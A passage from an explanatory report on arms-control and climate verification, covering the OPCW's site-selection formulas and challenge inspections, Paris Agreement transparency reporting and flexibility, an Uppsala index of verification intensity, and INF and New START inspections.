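The OPCW next divides each state's sites into four pools. Pools A, B and C hold the sites that inspectors have never visited, split into thirds from the highest scores to the lowest, and pool D holds the sites they have already visited. For 2015, the OPCW reserved 34 of the 169 OCPF inspections for pool D. It assigns 85 per cent of the remaining inspections to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C, which meant about 115 inspections for pool A that year. The OPCW inspects a few low-scoring sites for deterrence, since otherwise a government would know where it could safely hide something.

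A computer then draws sites at random from each pool. Half of a site's chance depends on geography. For this half, a state with n sites in the pool receives a weight of:

1 + (√n)/2

A state with 1,600 sites in a pool would get a weight of 1 + 40/2, or 21. A state with four sites would get 1 + 2/2, or 2. Dividing each state's weight equally among its sites gives 0.013 per site in the large state (21 ÷ 1,600) and 0.5 per site in the small one (2 ÷ 4). Based on this factor alone, a site in the small state is about 38 times as likely to be selected.

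No real state has that many sites. In 2022 the most any state had in one pool was about 350, which would give it a weight of 10.4. A site in the four-site state would then be about 17 times as likely to be selected as a site in the 350-site state.

The square root is a compromise between treating states equally and treating sites equally. When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first picked a state, giving each the same chance, and then picked a site within it. This made a site in a four-site state 400 times as likely to be chosen as one in a 1,600-site state. If every site had the same chance, the larger state would receive 400 times as many inspections as the smaller one. The IAEA's ceiling on inspection at plutonium plants also uses a square root.

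The other half of a site's chance depends on the scores. A state's weight is 1 plus half the square root of the sum of its sites' scores in the pool, and each site gets a share of that weight in proportion to its score. A high-scoring site is therefore more likely to be selected than a lower-scoring one in the same country, but the square root again favours small states.

Suppose a pool contained only two states, one with 350 sites scoring 100 each and the other with four sites scoring 5 each. When both halves are combined, each of the four low-scoring sites would still be about nine times as likely to be selected as each of the 350. Such sites can easily enter pool A because the OPCW takes the top third of *each state's* unvisited sites, however low they score globally.

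The annex also limits how many inspections a state can receive each year. The limit for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined is three plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites of both kinds, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with four sites can receive three inspections and one with 100 can receive eight. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a state with 1,600 sites has the same limit as one with 340. If the draw takes a state over its limit, the OPCW gives the extra inspections to other states.

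Even a country with a medium-sized chemical industry can reach its inspection limit. In 2024, 69 organisations in Britain declared OCPF production and one declared Schedule 3 production. If each had one site, Britain could receive at most six inspections that year, and it received six at OCPFs.

### Does the method find relevant sites?

The OPCW reviews the results every year, counting a site as highly relevant if it scores at least 100. According to its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022), such sites were 22 per cent of those open to inspection but accounted for 37 per cent of the inspections planned for 2021. According to the 2023 report, they were again 22 per cent of sites but made up 40 per cent of the 2022 selection. A highly relevant site was about 2.4 times as likely to be selected that year as any other site.

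That is a real improvement on a plain lottery, but less than the OPCW expected in 2011, when it predicted that 54 per cent of OCPF inspections would go to highly relevant sites. Part of the gap is probably because inspectors had already visited many of these sites by 2022. A first inspection moves a site into pool D and lowers its score for ten years.

Nearly all of the targeting comes from dividing sites into pools. In pool A in 2022, sites that scored below 10 made up 14 per cent of the pool but received 25 per cent of its inspections. Highly relevant sites made up 37 per cent of the pool and received 42 per cent of its inspections. A low-scoring site was therefore more likely to be selected than a highly relevant one, almost certainly because the formulas give weight to small states. The OPCW concludes that scores have little effect within a pool.

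It nevertheless judges that the method meets its goals. These reports measure a site's relevance by its score, so they can show that the OPCW selects high-scoring sites, but not that a high score means a plant is suited to making weapons. Some outside evidence supports the score, because when the OPCW revised the product factor G in 2011, it used inspectors' findings at plants to decide which product groups should get the highest values.

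The geographical spread of inspections looks more balanced than individual sites' odds of being inspected. Asian states had 59 per cent of the inspectable sites in the 2022 selection and were due to receive 51 per cent of the inspections. Eastern European states had 4 per cent of the sites and were due to receive 8 per cent of the inspections. The OPCW planned at least one industry inspection in 42 of the 79 states with inspectable facilities, or 53 per cent. Its guidelines set a minimum of 50 per cent and a preferred level of 60 per cent.

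Most states are running out of sites that inspectors have never visited. According to the OPCW, three-quarters of the 79 states had few or none left in 2022, and 15 more would soon be in the same position, leaving only four or five with many. If five states each received the maximum of 20 inspections a year, that would allow 100 first inspections, well below the 135 planned for 2015. The OPCW will have to make more repeat visits, even though thousands of sites in the largest chemical industries may never have been inspected.

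The selection also depends on governments declaring their sites on time. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 21 of the 90 states with something to declare for 2024 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. Most were weeks or months late, which does not necessarily affect the draw, because the OPCW usually makes it in the autumn. Kuwait's declaration was almost a year late, and a delay that long can keep a new site out of the draw or leave the OPCW working from old information.

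### Why the method is still "interim"

The OPCW introduced a version of this method in 2007 as a temporary measure and kept it temporary when revising it in 2011. It is temporary because it leaves out the third factor in the annex, proposals from member governments. The treaty required members to decide in 2000 on what basis they would make these proposals, for example by region, but they have still not agreed.

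If one government proposed more inspections in another country, that country would probably take it as an accusation. A country with a large chemical industry might also suspect a commercial motive. Most governments can accept a formula that doesn't take any government's suspicions into account, including their own.

Leaving out the proposals may even have made the system more acceptable, because it leaves little room for the political bias that Russia feared at the IAEA. The OPCW's formulas are public, so a government can estimate how many inspections to expect and check that the same formulas apply to its neighbours. It cannot predict which sites will be selected, because the draw is random. But it can see which entries in a declaration raise a site's score, and might be tempted to describe a pesticide plant as a type of plant that scores lower.

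### The dispute over 241 inspections

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year across the four classes. Travel restrictions then stopped most of them. The OPCW carried out 55 of the 169 OCPF inspections planned for 2020 and 38 of the 162 planned for 2021. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 industry inspections a year, 130 of them at OCPFs.

In November 2025 the OPCW's members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India objected to the figure for 2026. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, it told the Executive Council that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections without increasing its budget in cash terms. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, a statement to the yearly conference of all members, it argued that 241 would restore the earlier number rather than increase it, and that the members had already settled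 the matter in 2023.

Although India has a large chemical industry, it argued for a higher total number of inspections, citing the OPCW's core mandate. The limit on inspections per state may also give large producers a reason to prefer a higher total. If a large producer receives the maximum of 20 inspections whether the total is 241 or 210, a cut to 210 falls entirely on other states and raises the large producer's share.

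Britain also wanted more inspections. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the planned return to 241 inspections, and it supported the return again in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

Under the 2025 budget decision, spending for 2027 was preliminary and members were to reassess it in 2026. *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue from the Sussex Harvard Information Bank, lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on the draft budget for 2027. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by the time the full conference met in November, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its contributions. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called the situation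 "precarious", and the organisation might have to pause the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria.

A quarter of the budget is about €21 million, while the whole verification programme for 2026 was due to cost €33 million. Unless the OPCW receives the arrears, it may well fail to reach 241 inspections in 2027, whatever number its members have approved. The limit on industry inspection would then depend more on whether one large contributor pays than on any formula.

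### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors visit only the sites that a government has declared, and governments can leave sites out, as Syria did. To address secret sites, the convention allows any party to request a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

The Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request for a challenge inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking a request takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. The inspectors then go to the edge of the site, where they can watch what leaves while they negotiate access with the state. The state may delay their entry for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. It can also cover equipment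 or remove sensitive papers to protect unrelated secrets. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours.

According to the UK government, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused several parties of violating the convention. Britain and other states have held practice exercises with the OPCW.

A government considering a request has to weigh the risk that inspectors will find nothing. The notice period and the permitted delay add up to five days, which may be enough to clean a small laboratory or move its equipment. The suspected state could then present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser might also have had to reveal how it learned about the site, and might have to pay some of the costs if the Executive Council decided that it had abused the procedure. It could also expect a request to inspect its own military sites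 in return.

Governments have preferred milder measures. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples on British territory rather than demanding entry to a Russian laboratory. In 2021, 45 states used another part of the same article to send Russia written questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Written questions are much easier to send than inspectors, but the accused government decides what evidence to provide.

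Supporters of the procedure can reply that it may deter a government from building a secret weapons plant, because the government cannot rule out a request for an inspection. Nobody can count how often this has happened. But deterrence works only if governments expect someone to use the power eventually. Nobody has made a request in almost thirty years, and the first would be an extraordinary diplomatic event, so a government deciding whether to cheat would probably consider the risk small.

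## How do climate agreements lighten reporting for developing countries?

The climate agreements rely on governments' own reports of their greenhouse gas emissions instead of inspectors, so their unequal duties mostly concern reporting. Governments have argued over which gases and years to cover, how much detail to give, and who may question the figures. For years, a list drawn up in 1992 settled these questions. The Paris Agreement sets common rules for all its members, but a developing country may excuse itself from some of them.

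### The list of 1992

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) divides its members into two groups. Annex I lists the countries that belonged to the OECD, an organisation of industrialised economies, in 1992, along with Russia and other formerly communist states in Europe. All other members count as developing countries. Governments have since added a few European countries to the list, but South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are still outside it.

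An Annex I country must submit a yearly inventory of its emissions by gas and source. Experts have reviewed each inventory since 2003, visiting the country at least once every five years. In the 2010s these reviews took roughly 4,000 working days a year.

Countries outside Annex I had to send only occasional "national communications", which included some emissions figures but went through no review. In 2010 governments agreed to ask these countries for an update every two years, starting in 2014. Experts would "analyse" the updates instead of reviewing them, a milder word that reflected developing countries' resistance to international oversight. The least developed countries and small island states could report when they liked. Of the other 77 developing countries, seven had filed their first update by the end of 2014. By February 2020, 46 had done so, but seven of the twenty largest emitters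 in the developing world still had not.

China's record shows how much these lighter duties could leave unknown. China sent the UNFCCC its emissions inventory for 1994 in 2004, and its next one, for 2005, in 2012. Between those two reports, it overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Other governments knew this from outside estimates, but those relied heavily on Chinese energy statistics. In 2015, China's statisticians raised their figures for past coal use, by more than a tenth for some years. Outsiders knew even less about methane from mines and rice fields, which energy statistics barely cover.

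### Choosing one's own relief

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement replaced the two systems with a common one. In Decision 18/CMA.1, adopted in 2018, governments agreed that every member would file a "biennial transparency report" every two years, starting by 31 December 2024. Each report must include an emissions inventory and show the country's progress towards its own climate target. Developed countries must also report the money and help they give other countries. All members use the same calculation methods and cover the same five sectors: energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste.

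The decision offers "flexibility" to developing countries that need it in the light of their capacities. Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility, but it must name the provision concerned, briefly explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when it will be able to comply. The experts who review its report may not question its need for flexibility or its estimated dates. The Paris Agreement doesn't define "developing country", so in practice governments still rely largely on the 1992 division.

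Flexibility applies only to particular rules. Twelve reporting provisions allow it, and the main ones are in this table.

| Subject | Ordinary rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others that the country has reported before, included in its target or covered by international carbon trading |
| First year | Every year from 1990 | The reference year of the country's target, and every year from 2020 |
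| Latest year | No more than two years before filing | Three years before filing |
| Key categories (the largest sources) | Enough to cover 95 per cent of emissions | Enough to cover 85 per cent |
| Sources too small to estimate | Each below 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower, and below 0.1 per cent together | Each below 0.1 per cent or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower, and below 0.2 per cent together |
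| Uncertainty | Numerical estimates | A discussion in words for key categories, if data are lacking |
| Effects of climate policies | Estimates, as far as possible | Encouraged |
| Projections | Required, for at least 15 years beyond the next year ending in 0 or 5 | Encouraged, and may stop when the target ends |

The tonnes here are of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each gas by its warming effect over a century.

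The key-category rule saves work by reducing the number of sources for which a country should make every effort to use better methods. Suppose a country has six sources, which produce 60, 20, 8, 5, 4 and 3 per cent of its emissions. Its key categories are the five largest if they must cover 95 per cent of emissions, but only the three largest if they must cover 85 per cent. It still has to report the other three, but it can use simpler methods, such as multiplying the fuel sold by a standard international figure.

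The insignificance rule, by contrast, lets a country leave sources out altogether. A country that emits 3 billion tonnes a year could ordinarily omit just under 3 million tonnes, and with flexibility just under 6 million. Six million tonnes is a lot of gas, but it is only 0.2% of the country's total.

Developing countries get a larger concession on projections. A report filed in 2024 with data up to 2022 should ordinarily include projections to at least 2040. A developing country whose target ends in 2030 may end its projections that year or provide none.

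The least developed countries and small island states, nearly 80 in all, have wider discretion over whether and when to submit this information, and they don't have to explain what they lack. This discretion depends on belonging to a group, so it doesn't always match a country's capacity. Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, counts as a small island state, though it has made little use of the privilege. It filed regular updates under the old system and a first report, with projections, under the new one.

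### What the reviewers may do

A review team checks whether a report follows the rules, considers the country's progress towards its target, and recommends improvements. Governments nominate the team's experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each team has two leaders, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The team may not judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough or its policies adequate.

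For its first report, a country should host the review team. A developing country may instead choose a centralised review, in which the team meets in one place and may handle several countries. It also has three months to comment on the draft findings, compared with one month for a developed country. Even a visit is very different from an IAEA inspection, because the experts come with the government's consent to discuss its calculations, and governments have agreed that the whole process must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive".

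After the review, governments question each other about their reports at the UNFCCC's half-yearly meetings. A separate compliance committee follows up on missing reports. According to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), the committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing targets and reports, and wrote to the governments concerned. It can offer help and advice but cannot impose penalties.

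### Who has reported

Around 90 of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties submitted their first biennial transparency reports by the December 2024 deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. Sustainability Online's *90 parties to the Paris Agreement have submitted Biennial Transparency Reports* counts 57 developing countries among them. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, found that 90 reports were still missing at the end of February 2025, all from countries outside Annex I.

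Developing countries continued to file after the deadline. By June 2025, 67 had filed, including 15 least developed countries and small island states, according to a UNFCCC official cited in Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025). A year later the total was 91, including 27 from those two groups, according to the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026).

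In July 2026 the compliance committee counted 105 parties that had met the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 that had not. Nearly nine in ten of the countries with a duty to report had therefore done so, compared with about a third of those with discretion over reporting.

Reviewing the reports takes longer than collecting them. Experts completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, and more than 300 people took part, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. In June 2026 a record 37 countries presented their first reports to other governments, according to the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Another 37 were due to follow in November, which would leave 108 parties still to present. At 37 a session and two sessions a year, the last would present its first report in mid-2028,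 about eighteen months after the second reports are due.

The old division between Annex I and developing countries survives in how often they must report. Annex I countries still owe a yearly inventory under the 1992 convention, usually by mid-April, while developing countries owe one only every two years. The UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* page lists 38 parties that had filed inventories for this round by 20 May, and all of them except Kazakhstan were in Annex I. The other developing countries were not late, because the second reports are due by 31 December 2026.

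The UNFCCC no longer lists the United States among the parties due to file. The country submitted a first report, but its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump's government gave notice. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which created the duty to file a yearly inventory. The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, has left a system that required more of it than of China, the largest.

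### How countries used flexibility

According to the UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), 47 of the 66 developing countries whose first reports arrived by mid-April 2025 used at least one of the twelve flexibility provisions. Countries gave no date for improvement in nearly half of the cases where they used flexibility, although the rules require one. When they did give a date, most aimed to improve by their second report or by 2025, but many countries that reported fewer gases gave 2028.

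Most of the countries at a February 2026 workshop had used flexibility for their inventories, and several had used it for projections. Only two said they had used it for the effects of their policies, according to *Flexibility and improvement in BTR2* (2026) by the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement (PATPA), a forum where officials exchange experience of this reporting.

The UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026) gives three countries' explanations for using the provisions. Azerbaijan used all eight that apply to the emissions inventory and reported emissions for only four years, 1990 and 2020 to 2022. Its reasons included a shortage of trained people, faults in the official software for calculating uncertainty, and local staff's difficulty reading the guidelines in English. It plans to have the relevant parts translated.

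India, the third-largest emitter, also gave figures for four years, 2005 and 2020 to 2022. It expects to need ten years to supply a full series from 1990. It also used the lower threshold for key categories. It said it could not afford the studies needed for more precise estimates of emissions from road transport, the second-largest source in its inventory. Its projections stop at 2030 and are broken down by sector but not by gas.

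Brazil declined nearly all the relief available for its inventory. It reported every year from 1990, calculated the uncertainties, and kept to the 95 per cent threshold. It left out one gas, nitrogen trifluoride, for which it hopes to have results in 2028. It also provided no projections, saying that the government was still analysing and validating them.

### Money and staff

The Paris Agreement requires that developing countries receive support for reporting and for building the capacity to report. Most of the money comes through the Global Environment Facility, a fund that finances environmental projects in developing countries. Many governments have told the UNFCCC that applying takes too long and that the grants do not cover the full cost. India said late payment had left it less than two years to prepare its first report.

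Because funding is tied to individual projects, a ministry may hire consultants for one report and lose them before the next, along with their knowledge of the data and software. Many countries rely on a handful of trained people. Small island states complained that the reporting tools were designed for larger emitters and create extra work for understaffed teams.

Flexibility rules can only partly ease the reporting burden, because a country must document each use of them. One government told the UNFCCC that without clear guidance and lasting technical support, the rules could hinder reporting.

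### Does self-chosen relief bring more states into reporting?

Officials at a PATPA meeting in 2025 said that flexibility lets developing countries prepare a complete report despite their limited capacities. Filing numbers seem to support this. More than five years after the old two-yearly updates began, 55 developing countries had filed one, while 91 had filed the considerably more demanding Paris report within eighteen months of its first deadline.

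It is hard to tell how much of this increase is due to flexibility. Many governments had practice from the earlier updates, and they now had more training and a compliance committee writing to them. The least developed countries and small island states are a useful comparison because both systems let them report at their discretion. The number that reported tripled from 9 to 27, while among other developing countries it rose from 46 to 64. Reporting therefore grew proportionally faster in the group whose freedom not to report had not changed, which suggests that practice, money or encouragement mattered a good deal. But that group started from a very low base, and its members can also use the twelve provisions when they report.

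The stronger case for flexibility is that it helps explain why developing countries accepted common rules at all. They had long resisted heavier reporting and outside review. Under the Paris rules they accepted both, but each could decide how quickly to meet the hardest requirements. The 19 countries that used no flexibility evidently did not need it to file their reports. A country like Azerbaijan, whose report had gaps, might well have filed nothing without it.

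### Does it let capable states hide?

A government with many statisticians could claim to lack capacity whenever a figure was embarrassing. Nobody is allowed to challenge the claim, and many governments have ignored the duty to give a date and faced no consequences.

The inventory reliefs let such a government leave out little of its current emissions. The four gases that a country may omit make up about 2 per cent of world emissions, though the share can be higher in countries that make refrigerants or electronics. A country that has already reported one of these gases must keep reporting it. Brazil claimed much less relief in its inventory than it could have, which also counts against the objection.

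The UNFCCC received usable projections from only 30 parties (apparently counting the EU and its members as one), which together produced less than a third of world emissions in 2020. The 30 included Georgia, Ghana and the Maldives but not Brazil, China or Saudi Arabia, which had all filed reports and surely have more economists and modellers than the Maldives. Brazil explained that its government had results but had not yet approved them, which is hardly a lack of capacity. Russia, which belongs to Annex I and has no evident claim to flexibility, is also missing, so some large emitters evidently leave out projections whether or not the rules allow it.

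Projections show whether a government expects its policies to meet its target, which an inventory of its 2022 emissions can't show. Relief from reporting projections therefore deprives other governments of more information than any other relief, and a capable state has the most reason to claim it. This doesn't prove that any particular government is hiding its projections, and the rules prevent reviewers from finding out whether one is.

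A modest change would let each country keep choosing its own relief but make it expire on the date the country has named. The country could renew the relief by publishing a new explanation, and reviewers could at least note how often it had done so. Governments must complete a first review of the reporting rules by 2028. By then they should know whether Brazil has kept its promise to include projections in its second report.

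## Do treaties inspect more where the danger is greater?

Treaties do not always inspect most where cheating could do the most harm. The NPT leaves the five nuclear-weapon states almost uninspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to matching inspection to danger, but its lottery for choosing sites favours those in small states over riskier plants in large ones. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have looked for a pattern across more treaties.

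### Scoring 31 agreements

In September 2026 the university's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament published a comparison of 31 arms control agreements. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of its verification, based on six features:

- how many separate means of checking it provides (weight 2)
- how much access inspectors get (weight 2)
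- whether inspections happen automatically or the inspected state can delay or refuse them (weight 1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (weight 1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts

Independence and national technical means have smaller weights, so the other four features make up more than 70 per cent of the score.

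| Agreement | Subject | Who checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | The two parties | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | The two parties | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | The two parties | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | The IAEA | 48.82 |
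| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | The members | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspectorate | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | The members | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | The members | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter. But there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, yet it scores 40 points lower than START I, nearly three times the average gap. Open Skies, which restricts no weapons, scores above the high-risk average.

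Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand strict verification, and each could insist on it. Treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The study began at an online research sprint in April 2026, where more than 20 teams worked for two days, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. The team chose the weights itself, and users of its online tool can change them and see how the rankings change. Much of START I came from the INF Treaty, and much of New START came from START I, so the three highest scores are closer to one independent case than to three. If 15 of the agreements were high-risk and averaged 35 points, removing these three treaties would lower that average to about 30 and eliminate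 more than a third of the gap between high-risk and low-risk agreements.

The score can also miss what makes a treaty strong. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main members' observers go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, which is freer access than any nuclear inspector gets under the NPT. The treaty probably scores only 17.35 because it has one simple right, while START I has a dozen types of inspection. The index also measures only what governments agreed to, so New START keeps its 56.84 points although inspections under it stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

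### Who does the inspecting

The centre's database also records who carries out each check. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (June 2026), analysed 99 verification provisions in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other under 95 per cent of the provisions (58 of 61, according to *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues). In multilateral treaties, international bodies carry out the checks under 47.4 per cent of the provisions. *Who Watches?* splits that figure into 26 per cent for bodies that the treaty itself set up, such as the OPCW, and 21 per cent for outside bodies.

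One reason is that a two-state treaty has only one pair of members, while a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs, too many for anyone to organise mutual inspection among them all. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This may be why international bodies are responsible for nine of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections. But a body with this power may not use it, as the OPCW's record shows.

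International bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and the organisation for the nuclear test ban treaty runs 337 monitoring facilities. A permanent body can spread the cost of this equipment over many countries and years, and it has far more sites than inspectors. A treaty with many members will therefore probably rely on instruments for most routine checks and send people when something looks wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose the same order for AI.

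These are percentages of provisions, not of treaties or visits. A few US–Soviet agreements with many types of inspection probably contain most of the 61 bilateral provisions, so the 95 per cent mainly reflects how those two rivals dealt with each other.

### Equal quotas, unequal arsenals

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The American government wanted equality "both in limits and rights" from the beginning, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987).

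The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) gave each side the same quota of short-notice inspections: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side could make 185 of these visits over 13 years. Inspectors also visited the declared sites at the start to check the initial figures, and they watched the missiles being destroyed.

According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States declared 31 facilities and the Soviet Union 133. Both sides had the same quota of short-notice inspections, which allowed about six for each American facility but only 1.4 for each Soviet one. Other inspections offset this imbalance because their number depended on how many sites and missiles each side had. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By the end, American inspectors had carried out 851 inspections, and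 inspectors from the Soviet Union and its successor states had carried out 540.

### Living beside a missile factory

The treaty also let each side station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory. The United States wanted this because of the plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The plant was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. The two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons, so satellite images could not show which one was leaving the plant.

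The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how inspectors told SS-25 missiles from the banned SS-20s. They weighed and measured any wagon large enough to hold a banned missile, and made an image of the missile through its canister. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year to look inside. They could patrol the plant's perimeter at any hour but could not enter the plant.

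The United States had no comparable factory, since it was not making any missile that looked like a banned one. It offered a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for its Pershing II missiles until 1987. Soviet inspectors lived there and checked vehicles at the gate. They were unlikely to find anything, but the Soviet government could say that it had the same inspection right as the United States.

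American negotiators did much the same for START I, which limited long-range missiles. They wanted to keep monitoring Soviet production of mobile missiles, although the United States had never deployed any mobile missiles of that range. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and named a "final assembly area" at the plant that made the missile's first stage, which gave Soviet inspectors an American factory to monitor.

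The exchange ended after one side no longer had any production to inspect. Russian inspectors left Utah in 2001, after the United States stopped making the motors. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until START I was about to expire in December 2009. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quotes a source close to the talks saying that Moscow did not want the monitoring to continue, partly because Russia had not monitored any similar American plant since 2001. New START did not provide for such monitoring. Votkinsk was by then producing all of Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, so its importance to American inspectors had hardly fallen.

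### Satellites that neither side may block

Most of what the United States and the Soviet Union knew about each other's forces came from national technical means, such as satellites. They would have used satellites without any treaty, but the treaties made the satellites more useful. Under the INF Treaty, neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them in ways that impeded verification.

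To make some missiles easier to see, it also let either side ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs of the missile shelters at one base for long-range road-mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open the roofs and move the missiles outside, and had to keep them there until 12 hours after the request. Both sides had this right, but only the Soviet Union had such bases.

All ten clauses in the Uppsala database that protect satellite observation, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in bilateral treaties. One likely reason is that few states had their own satellites when governments wrote these agreements, and a promise not to interfere with satellites mainly benefits countries that have them. In a treaty with many members, states without satellites would have to trust what others told them or rely on a shared service.

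Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests that a host country could uncover its warheads while a satellite passed overhead. Analysts could then work out the maximum number of warheads, though they could not tell real ones from decoys.

### How New START's inspections ended

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases, where inspectors could choose one missile and count the warheads on it, and eight were at places such as storage sites and test ranges. START I had allowed 28 comparable inspections, but under New START inspectors could do in one visit what had previously taken two. Russia also had fewer sites, about 34 compared with 60, so inspectors could cover a larger share of them.

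New START also applied parity to missile tests. START I had required both sides to broadcast nearly all the data from their test flights. Russia objected to keeping this rule because it was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russia would have given away more. The two sides agreed instead to exchange data on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year.

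In the treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that both countries grew used to having their forces "laid bare to the other side".

The pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the weapons limits but stopped providing data. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors from its bases, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative records. Each side could punish the other only by forgoing information about the other's weapons or by ending the limits.

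In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently never replied formally. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades.

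The INF Treaty's inspections stopped on schedule in 2001, but its missile ban was permanent. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019, ending the treaty. By then, neither side had been able to inspect the other under the treaty for 18 years.

### Equality was not enough

Symmetry explains the form of these inspections well, including the otherwise puzzling monitoring in Utah, but it is less useful for explaining when governments accept them. According to the State Department, the Soviet Union reached rough parity with the United States in the mid-1970s, yet the SALT II treaty of 1979 had no on-site inspections. The United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads in 2002 with no verification provisions, although START I inspections were still running. The danger and the parties were much the same in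 all these cases, but the amount of inspection varied widely.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman offers another explanation, based on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. A government won't sign an agreement if it is sure its rival will cheat. Political upheaval in the rival country makes the government less sure, and an agreement may be worth the risk if it includes enough inspection to catch cheating. In 1987 American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Soviet officials were trying to interpret Reagan's troubles at home. Vaynman's explanation fits the timing of the INF Treaty better than parity does, but it doesn't explain why the terms had to be equal.

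Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a state to attack. Under reciprocal inspection, each government still faces that danger but gains a similar view of its rival.

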